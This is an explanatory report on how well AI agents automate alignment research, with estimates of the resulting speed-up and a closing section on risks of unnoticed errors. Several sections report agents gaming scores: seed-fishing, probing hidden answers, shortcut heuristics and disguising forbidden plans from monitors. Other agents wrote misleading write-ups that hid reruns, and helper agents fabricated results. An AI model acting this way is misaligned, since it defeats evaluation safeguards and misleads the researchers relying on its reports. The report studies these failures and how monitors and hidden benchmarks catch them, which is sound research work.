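In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents the problem of weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a stronger model is trained on a weaker model's answers. The agents were scored on the share of the performance gap they recovered, where 1 would match training the stronger model on correct answers. The weaker and stronger models were both small, and had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

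Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per hour of agent time.

Each agent started with a different and deliberately vague suggestion, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though they still scored nearly three times as high as the people. Early trials suggested that more guidance could do harm, since agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow or choose from a list of detailed ideas written in advance.

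The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In a related mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. In a coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked instead of having the strong model judge it. Some trained the same method many times with different random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Others worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up.

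Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the set-up. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, around ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), says the researchers caught and disqualified entries that used such tricks. But the agents could still choose among methods by their scores on the test data, so 0.97 probably overstates how well the best method works.

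A fairer test is whether the methods work elsewhere. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about double the coding score of the human-tuned methods. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse at coding. The researchers also tried one method, and only one, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance, and they suspect they adapted the method poorly.

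Anthropic concedes that the problem was "unusually well-suited to automation" because it had a single objective measure of success.

### Reducing ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a test closer to everyday alignment work. They had agents look for training methods that make a model behave better. They chose ten failures, including deception, flattery, inventing facts, leaking private information and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each one, they picked a small open model with plenty of room to improve.

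Work on a failure began with four agents that searched the literature and wrote a shared guide to existing methods. Five more agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel. Each of them repeated the same steps:

1. Read the guide and the results so far, search the web, and choose a method to try.
2. Write a short paper describing the method, and submit the code to an AI monitor for approval.
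3. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one high-end chip.
4. Send the trained model to a separate program for scoring, and post the result where the other agents can see it.

The agents continued for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

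gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

On one test of invented facts, for example, the untrained model scored 0.577. A method that raised the score to 0.70 would close 0.123 / 0.423 = 29% of the gap to 1.0.

The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that closes 40%, 40% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 20%, compared with an ordinary average of 28%. A method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks scores zero.

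### The safeguards and what they caught

Wen and Kirchner had also worked on the weak-to-strong study, and the new set-up blocked several of the tricks agents had used there. Agents now submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, so they couldn't discover the right answers by changing one answer at a time. The monitor rejected code that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a more capable model.

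The researchers also kept one benchmark for each failure hidden. The agents knew it existed, but their user account didn't have permission to read it. Each hidden benchmark differed from the visible ones in some important way. For example, the one for disguised harmful requests used kinds of disguise that the agents' methods had not been scored on. For all ten failures, the method with the best score on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one.

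This depended on having several visible benchmarks. When the agents tuned a method on only one, the improvement did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues ran two further tests. In the first, they applied the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement persisted. In the second, they used Petri, an automated auditing tool in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every type of failure. Because nobody had used Petri to choose these methods, this result is the cleanest evidence that they worked.

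The short papers dealt with a different problem. A researcher can always invent a good reason for a result after seeing it, so each paper had to explain the method and why it should work before the agent trained anything. The system then froze the text and published it with the result. A second monitor compared each paper with the code and rejected the paper if the two didn't match or an important detail was missing.

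A final monitor read the agents' full records, including their reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and the researchers reported none as a best method. The true rate of cheating could be higher, because the monitor ran on the same model as the agents. Chen and colleagues also say the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

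The capability check, which was meant to reject methods that made a model less useful, was the weakest safeguard. It tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, but it rejected a method only if the confidence interval for the new score fell entirely below the interval for the old one. With 200 questions and a score of around 70%, each interval on the instruction-following test would extend about 6 points either way, so a model could lose 12 points and still pass.

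Instruction-following got worse for all ten of the reported methods, and on five of the failures it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. None of these drops was large enough to fail the check, so a team that looked only at whether a method had passed would miss them. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

### Agents against 28 researchers

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety suggested 30 methods for seven of the ten failures. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

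The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with about $150 for a researcher.

Those figures make the agents look better than they were. The researchers got one attempt and never saw a score, so they couldn't fix a bad setting or drop an idea that failed. At least one human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero on only four of the seven failures. On those four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human idea.

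The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, which inflates it. If 150 methods were equally good and chance varied their scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would typically be about 5 points too high. Because of these problems, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison of people and agents.

The $4 covers only the use of the AI model, not the chips that trained the small models or the time people spent choosing and checking benchmarks. The $22 an hour in the weak-to-strong study, which included computing, is probably a better guide to running costs, though it too leaves out people's time. Even so, agents were far cheaper per hour than researchers.

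The agents were probably better at refining ideas. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without pressure. They differed mainly in the details, which the agents could adjust after every score. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction, although both groups had access to the same human-written literature.

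The improvements were also partial. In two side experiments on flattery, the full team of agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap. The paper's title limits its claim to well-characterised failures, but the blog version's title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits that limit.

Chen and colleagues then tried the approach on a much stronger model. They gave an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training, to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 to work on. In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the agent had been optimising for that same audit, which covers only the ten failures, while the released model's training had to prepare it for much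 more.

### Matching a recent human discovery

Agents did much worse when Epoch AI asked them to invent a new training technique. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test built around a recent paper that the models had never seen. That paper introduced self-distillation policy optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

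On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but it slowed training, and some of the gain came from steps the task's rules didn't allow. With those steps excluded and training time held equal, the figure was 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. According to Owen's full report, Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

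Both models' write-ups made their results sound better than they were. The agents had rerun nearly identical training many times so that chance would eventually produce a good score, and their logs show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention its own reruns at all. Both write-ups described the agents' methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or already existed.

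This was also the most common form of cheating in Chen and colleagues' study, where a hidden benchmark and a monitor limited its effects. Owen and Bye's team had to check the submissions by hand, which reduces the value of the agents' work. METR (2026) had a similar problem evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested the same way, and its estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated those attempts.

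Newer models did better but still fell short of the original paper's results, even though they probably had an unfair advantage, since GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 showed signs of having learned about the technique in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique, without saying so. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. These agents evidently had difficulty carrying out a known idea as well as thinking of a new one.

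### Two unpublished research questions

The tests described so far all gave agents a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents a research question and asked for a paper. The questions came from two studies that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for.

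An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on AI use, plus chips for experiments. An author from each original study then reviewed the agent's paper and scored it from 1 to 6. The paper on personas got a 2 and the other got a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents were good at engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' early hypotheses also resembled the human authors' own.

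The agents went wrong in interpreting their experiments. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but committed to one method after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets and ruled them all out within 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left but never returned to any of the six. It wrote a paper arguing that no signal inside the model could do the job. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

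The two agents sent their drafts to several AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. A person might have started again in response, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. They gave the most serious objections about the same weight as minor ones, and took the most lenient review as encouragement. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

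Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results. Helper agents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time. The agents also gave up appealing claims when the evidence went against them, but the paper they produced was still bad.

The study covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they already had their own answers in mind. The agents had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them towards publishing a weak negative result. To check whether the software around the model had caused the mistakes, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool. The model used up its budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

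### Where agents succeed

The most informative comparison is between two experiments that both used Claude Opus 4.8. The model did well on the ten alignment failures and badly on the two open questions.

| | Agents' model | What decided success | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Automatic score | Two people tuning known methods for a week | 0.97 against 0.23 |
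| Chen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | Automatic scores, some hidden | One-attempt ideas from 28 researchers | Agents ahead on all seven failures compared |
| Owen and Bye | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | Automatic score | A successful new technique | 15% and 2% of its gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | The original authors' judgement | The standard of a leading conference | Both papers rejected |

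In Chen and colleagues' study, people made the difficult judgements before the agents started. They decided which failures mattered and which benchmarks measured them properly, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark. The agents then had to find training that raised the score. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents had to decide for themselves whether a dataset was convincing, whether a failed experiment ruled out an idea, and when the question had been answered.

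The score also has to measure something close to the real goal. An agent that always picks the most common answer to a mathematics problem gets a high score for weak-to-strong training without doing any of that training. Wen and colleagues found that such shortcuts could pass a test on harder problems, because the same pattern appeared in them too.

This suggests that the hypothetical researcher whose model cheats on coding tests could build several measures of cheating, keep one hidden, and let agents search for training data that improves the model's scores on the others. She would still have to decide whether those measures capture what she means by cheating. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

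Other studies with automatic scores fit the pattern. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tested four agents on 20 scientific benchmarks, and all four improved on published methods on average. The best agent's average gain was 10.4%, but three benchmarks accounted for about 60% of its total gain, and its average on the other 17 was about 5%. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026), an agent running on Claude Opus 5 looked for simple alternatives to published deep-learning methods. Its median score across 36 tasks was 0.955, on a scale where 0 matches a trivial prediction and 1 matches the published method.

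Epoch AI's test is the clearest counterexample, since it had an automatic score and the agents still failed. An agent can learn from a score that an idea is bad and still not think of a better one. The human comparison was also much tougher, because a published technique is usually one of the attempts that worked, while the 28 researchers' ideas were first attempts that they couldn't revise. Achieving 15% of a published success therefore doesn't mean an agent is 15% as good as a typical researcher. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, which may also have held it back.

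The time each attempt takes probably matters too. Agents working on the ten failures could test an idea in half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only after a model has worked for days.

AI agents have also had apparent successes on open-ended work. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), an AI reviewer gave papers by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an average score of 5.45. Human papers that a leading conference had rejected averaged 5.34, and those the conference had accepted averaged 5.59. But the reviewer is a poor judge of quality, since it scored accepted papers only a quarter of a point higher than rejected ones. It also appears to be the reviewer that Kirgis and colleagues found most lenient, which recommended accepting early drafts of the papers their human experts rejected.

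Human reviewers have also accepted AI-written papers, including one at a 2025 workshop and one at a major language conference. People helped prepare the manuscript for the conference paper. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence. Developers can submit many papers and announce only the successes, and conference reviewing is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

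All four main tests used models that companies have since replaced. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Results on work graded by people have improved less clearly. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on Epoch AI's own work, such as planning research projects, in *We tried to automate Epoch*, and the best models met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Hong repeated the test in November with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none reached the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

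## How much faster alignment research could go

AI agents can now do some parts of an alignment project overnight, at a much lower hourly cost than a researcher. The time this saves on the whole project depends on how long those parts used to take and how long the rest still takes.

### From faster tasks to faster research

A researcher who knows how she divided her time before AI, and how much faster AI makes each task, can calculate her overall speed-up:

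overall speed-up = 1 / (sum of each task's share of time ÷ that task's speed-up)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Amdahl's 1967 version was about computers, where adding processors shortens only the part of a program that can run in parallel. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same reasoning to work done with AI and treats the novel part of a task as the part AI doesn't shorten.

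Suppose, as an invented example, that a researcher worked a 40-hour week before using AI. She spent 18 hours coding and running experiments, which AI makes 3 times as fast, and 14 hours on analysis and writing, which AI makes 1.3 times as fast. She spent the other 8 hours deciding what to study and talking to colleagues, which AI doesn't speed up.

1 / (0.45/3 + 0.35/1.3 + 0.20) = 1 / 0.62 ≈ 1.6

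She now finishes the old week's work in about 25 hours. If coding and running experiments took no time at all, the first term would be zero, but her overall speed-up would still be only 1 / 0.47, or about 2.1. If better help raised her speed-up on analysis and writing from 1.3 to 2, her overall speed-up would be 1.9, about the same as from making the coding and experiments 10 times as fast.

The 8 hours of work that AI doesn't speed up used to be a fifth of her week, and are now about a third of the time she needs for the same work. OpenAI expects a similar shift for its own researchers, with the least automatable tasks taking up more of their effort and becoming the important bottlenecks. Unless those 8 hours shrink, speeding up the rest of her work can't make her more than 5 times as fast as she was without AI.

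She also has to check what the AI produces. If that takes 4 hours, or 10% of the original week, her speed-up falls to 1 / 0.72, or about 1.4, and checking uses up about a quarter of the time she saved. The 10% is a guess, and good data on it are scarce. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that after about a third of their requests, they asked it to clarify, check or revise its output. They did so more often when the request called for more scientific expertise. But this count doesn't measure how long the follow-up took or include any checking the scientists did themselves.

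### What the formula leaves out

Research takes computing power as well as people, and a researcher who works faster doesn't automatically get more chips. Redwood Research suggests a rough formula for AI research that includes both:

research speed = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in computing power for experiments)^0.45

If labour goes 1.6 times as fast and computing power stays the same, research goes 1.6^0.55, or about 1.3, times as fast. Redwood Research considers exponents for labour as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make research 1.15 to 1.4 times as fast. The speedup could be even smaller if labour and computing power are strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) raises this possibility.

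Time spent waiting for experiments to run also limits the speedup. Suppose each experiment takes a day to set up and a day to run, and AI halves the set-up time. Each experiment then takes a day and a half instead of two days, which is 1.33 times as fast. The researcher can work on another project during the run, but if every experiment depends on the result of the last one, ten of them still take at least ten days, however short the set-up is.

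The formula also assumes that she does the same work as before, so it measures gains in speed, not value. In the example she has about 15 hours a week left over, or 11 after checking. She might spend them on an unnecessary dashboard or on research that nobody could have done by hand. A task that took up none of the old week has a share of zero, so it adds nothing to the result however valuable it is. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites a 1988 counterpoint to Amdahl's law, Gustafson's law, in which people use extra processors to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. The teams of agents that tried about 150 training methods for each alignment failure are an example, since few research groups would have attempted that many.

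Errors can also use up saved time long after a project seems finished. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal AI model on October 6, 2026. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. In the invented example, if the researcher had to repeat one project in ten because of mistakes her checks missed, her speed-up would fall from 1.4 to under 1.3.

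### Published estimates

The best-known estimates are partly guesses by people who know the AI companies well. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt, lists his best guesses about the start of April 2026. He thought AI was making engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as productive as if they worked 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. "Engineering" here includes meetings and design decisions as well as coding, but it is only part of research. He later raised the figure for Anthropic to about 1.75 in a comment on the forum copy, to account for Claude Mythos.

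Greenblatt's figure is lower than many engineers would report because it is closer to a value gain than a speed gain. He thinks the engineers' current tasks might take 3 to 20 times as long without AI, but his figure estimates how much faster a company's staff would have to work without AI for the company to be as well off as it is with AI.

His estimate for overall AI progress was only 1.15 to 1.2. Redwood Research's post on Mythos uses a second set of guesses that shows how a labour gain can shrink that much. It puts the gain for all of Anthropic's staff at about 1.55. With no extra computing power, AI research would then go 1.55^0.55, or 1.27, times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to such research and the rest to bigger training runs, so overall progress would go 2/3 × 1.27 + 1/3 = 1.18 times as fast. Alignment research has no obvious equivalent to bigger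 training runs, so 1.27 is the more relevant figure.

In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) reached a higher estimate from the eightfold rise in how much code Anthropic's engineers ship. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up nothing else, then used the same square-root equation as METR's example of documents and pull requests. If code output rises eightfold and everything else stays level, value rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

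Amdahl's law gives a much lower answer for similar inputs. If coding takes half the week and becomes 8 times as fast, the same work gets done 1 / (0.5/8 + 0.5) = 1.78 times as fast. Kwa's figure of 2.83 is higher because he assumes researchers keep spending half their time coding, and that the extra code is useful, though less so than the first batch. The size of the gap therefore depends on how useful the extra code is.

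Kwa tested how much his answer depended on how well code can substitute for other research work. The answer changed little, and the gain stayed between about 2.6 and 3.1 over a wide range of assumptions. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have shifted their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding at least 23 times as fast for output to rise eightfold. That speed-up frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they will be coding almost all week, and a speed-up of about 4 is enough to explain the same increase.

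Other assumptions matter more. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the gain falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also writes nearly twice as many lines for the same job, for which there is weak evidence from METR's first developer trial, the gain falls to around 2. The share of time spent coding is also uncertain. If it is 30% instead of half, the simple version gives 8^0.3, or about 1.9. Kwa's central guess is 2.5, but he says others at METR disagree. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

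Kwa's and Greenblatt's estimates cover nearly the same months, so better models probably explain little of the difference. Kwa and Greenblatt disagree mostly about how much to trust a count of code. The medians in METR's survey of technical workers, 1.4 to 2, fall mostly between the two estimates, but they are self-reported.

Much larger figures usually apply to single tasks. METR (2026) had an AI model read 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of its technical staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. These apply only to work the staff chose to do with an agent, so in Amdahl's formula they are the speed-up for that share of the work. Someone who works 13 times as fast on a fifth of her work, and no faster on the rest, is only about 1.2 times as fast overall.

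Another approach is to measure AI progress directly. The Rundown AI reports that METR, in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, found the company's models improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The figure is well above Greenblatt's 1.2 from April, though models had improved in the meantime. But METR had no comparison group, and faster progress on clearly defined tasks may not extend to research with vaguer goals, including much of alignment.

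### An estimate from safety research

The only detailed estimate for safety work comes from a researcher's account of one project. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* describes work on parameter decomposition, which tries to split a neural network into parts that people can understand. The researcher had believed that safety research mainly lacks good ideas, and that a tenfold speed-up would therefore require AI capable enough to be dangerous. Daily work on the project suggested otherwise.

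The team would run a method on toy models with many different settings, study the graphs, adjust the method and start again. They had more than 20 possible versions of the training objective to compare, and this cycle took up most of their time. Agents could run a few rounds each and give the researchers a selection of results and suggestions. The researchers would still need to come up with good ideas, but they would get feedback on them much sooner. The author estimated that after 6 to 12 months of improvements to the tools, without better models, the project could go 3 to 5 times as fast as it had a year earlier.

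Two months later, the author lowered this estimate to 1.5 to 2 times. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, so experiments that used to take less than an hour now took more than three, and the results were harder to interpret. More of the work was thinking about which version made sense. The author still believed the earlier pessimism had been wrong, but by less than they had claimed in the first post.

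Both figures are one person's estimates for tools that didn't exist yet. The difference between them is more informative, because the same people on the same project expected much less from AI once their feedback became slower and less clear. A commenter who also does this kind of research agreed that people waste a lot of time on menial steps, but doubted that those steps would be easy to give to agents.

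### Whether capabilities research speeds up first

Faster alignment research is less reassuring if the AI systems it is meant to make safe are improving even faster. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will reach a tenfold speed-up before safety research does. A tenfold speed-up is far beyond any current estimate. In an earlier forecast that the post cites, experts gave a 20% chance that AI research would go even 3 times as fast by 2029.

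The author scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, then took a weighted average for each area. A higher score means AI should speed the area up more easily. The two factors with the most weight are how clear the feedback is and how much the area depends on labour rather than computing power.

| Research area | Clear feedback | Depends on labour, not computing | Overall |
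|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety* | | | |
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Alignment theory | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned system can do) | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| *Capabilities* | | | |
| Algorithms for initial training | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
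| Later training methods | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Training data | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Software that turns models into agents | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Efficiency | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.1 |

Capabilities research averages 6.4 and safety research 5.2. One of the two main factors favors capabilities research, because its researchers can see more easily whether something worked. The other favors safety research, because its researchers are less likely to run short of chips. The averages would be equal only if the weight on computing power more than doubled, from 2.5 to about 5.4, so the ranking is fairly stable against changes in that one weight.

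The scores themselves are much less reliable. The forecast took about a week and combines its author's judgements with ratings from three AI models. The difference between scores of 5.9 and 6.2 can't be converted into months, and the author notes that a big advance in AI could speed up all ten areas almost at once. One commenter objected that the forecast assumes capabilities research needs less creativity than alignment research. That may be true of improving today's language models, but discovering the next kind of system could take as much insight as alignment does. The author agreed that the forecast would be less relevant in that case.

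The low score for alignment theory should also be split up, because proofs are easier to check than most research. The mathematics OpenAI released in October included formal versions of many proofs, which a computer can verify. Theorists who can state an exact conjecture may soon get a great deal of help from AI, but deciding whether the conjecture is useful for understanding real AI systems remains a fuzzy task.

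The parameter decomposition project is consistent with the forecast, since it shows only that some safety research can speed up a lot and that the speedup depends on fast, clear feedback. The forecast's author recommends creating more of that feedback, for instance by building models with known flaws for researchers to practise on. Other suggestions are to write detailed research proposals for agents to carry out, and to give safety researchers a new model a month before anyone uses it to improve capabilities.

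### What companies could measure

Better data could settle much of this. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI is automating research and what effects this has. To compare safety teams with others, they recommend starting with staff surveys and with tests of AI on both safety and other research tasks. Staff would estimate how much faster AI makes each type of work and how many hours a week it saves, and companies could compare the answers from, say, their safety and pre-training teams. Randomised trials of people, AI systems and mixed teams could also provide this comparison, but would take much more effort.

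Two of their other proposals would supply numbers for the speed-up formula. One is software that uses AI to sort researchers' on-screen work into activities such as writing code, analysing results and reviewing AI output. It would show how much time checking takes, but not how much thinking people do away from their desks. The other is to follow up a random sample of AI-produced code and analyses, recording who reviewed each one, what defects turned up and when. This would help estimate the harm errors do later, but it would miss defects that nobody finds, and existing checks may be better at catching human mistakes than AI ones.

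Tracking software that starts now would record a week that AI has already changed, so its shares can't be used directly in Amdahl's formula. Instead, multiplying each current share by that task's speed-up and adding the results gives the overall speed-up. The researcher in the invented example now spends about 24% of her working time on coding and experiments, 43% on analysis and writing, and 32% on the rest, excluding any checking. Her overall speed-up is again 0.24 × 3 + 0.43 × 1.3 + 0.32 × 1 = 1.6.

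### A range for different kinds of alignment work

Until someone collects such data, any range for alignment research is an inference. The range in the table applies Amdahl's formula to invented shares of time. In the low case, AI makes the most suitable tasks 3 times as fast and others 1.3 times as fast, and checking takes 10% of the original week. In the high case, the speed-ups are 10 times and 2 times, and checking takes 5%.

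| Kind of work | Large speed-up | Small speed-up | No change | Overall speed-up (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a known failure that has good automatic tests | 60% | 25% | 15% | 1.6 to 2.6 |
| Proving conjectures that someone has stated exactly | 50% | 20% | 30% | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| Studying large models with slow or unclear results | 40% | 35% | 25% | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| Choosing research directions and judging overall safety | 10% | 30% | 60% | 1.0 to 1.2 |

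The third row roughly matches the revised estimate for parameter decomposition. The first could be too low because agents can try far more methods than a person would, which the formula doesn't count. All four estimates could be too high for a university or small organisation that can't afford as much AI or computing power as the companies use. They also don't account for errors that surface later.

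The last row is the least certain because almost nobody has measured AI's effect on this kind of work. Researchers would also have to make these decisions more often if experiments ran faster.

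## Which alignment research tasks risk unnoticed quality loss

Faster research is useful only if people can tell when it is wrong. A bug that crashes an experiment may take a researcher an afternoon to fix, but one that makes a dangerous model look safe could go unnoticed until its developer has released the model.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that handing alignment research to AI agents could make unnoticed errors like this more common. They are concerned about agents that have no hidden goal but still produce convincing research that is wrong. They leave aside cases where agents sabotage the research on purpose, and cases where people and agents fail to align a model and know they have failed.

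### The argument and its premises

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a series of AI models. Agents running on the current model work with people to study the next one and produce an overall safety assessment, which here is the probability that the next model isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps to assess its own successor. One mistaken assessment could therefore put a misaligned model to work on all the later ones.

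The argument has four premises:

1. Researchers can't safely test a powerful model's alignment directly, so they have to rely on proxy measures.
2. Judging what those proxies reveal is a hard-to-supervise task, so people will make systematic mistakes about it.
3. People will find AI agents' mistakes on such tasks harder to spot than human researchers' mistakes.
4. A company may deploy a model before anyone discovers the mistake, and the harm may then be impossible to undo.

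Few alignment researchers would dispute that they use proxies. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) makes a similar point about the tests companies report. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks.

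The claim that human judgement is systematically flawed rests mostly on the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They gave up this belief only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physicists corrected the error because hypotheses in physics are fairly easy to test. Bowkis and colleagues note that this kind of correction has worked less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

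This history is good evidence that experts can agree on something false for decades, but weaker evidence that alignment researchers' judgement is biased in one direction. Random mistakes would partly cancel out over many judgements, while a shared bias towards calling models safe would not.

The last premise is easiest to see in how people assess models now. METR (2026) reviewed a report by Anthropic on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, and was confident that the risk was low partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR also agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found the company's evidence for this inadequate, however, and relied on later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Waiting to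 see what happens is reasonable when a model is too weak to do great harm, but with a stronger model, the first clear sign of a mistake could be a catastrophe.

### Why AI errors might be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons. The most important is that developers train models to produce work people approve of. This training removes only the mistakes people notice.

Suppose an agent makes 50 obvious mistakes and 50 subtle ones in a batch of papers. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones, so they find 50 and miss 50. Training on their feedback then cuts the obvious mistakes to 5 and the subtle ones to 45. Reviewers now find only 9 mistakes and miss 41. A manager who counted only the mistakes reviewers found would think the work had improved more than fivefold, but the number of unnoticed mistakes has fallen by less than a fifth.

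In this example there are still fewer unnoticed errors than before. For the total to rise, training would also have to teach the agent to make wrong work more convincing, or the agent would have to produce much more work. Both are plausible. Reviewers in the consulting experiment gave higher marks to wrong recommendations when people had written them with AI, and agents can produce more research than people can read. Reviewers will probably also spend less time on each paper as the number of papers grows.

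Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could identify an AI-written test as a test from clues that a reviewer wouldn't think to check. An attentive reviewer could spot a more obvious clue, such as a filename that shows it is a test.

Copies of one model also have the same weights, the numbers set during training, so they will tend to share blind spots. Ten human research groups share many assumptions too, but they differ more than ten copies of one model do. Finally, aligning systems far more capable than people may require arguments that people can't follow. This is a prediction about future research and has the least evidence of these reasons.

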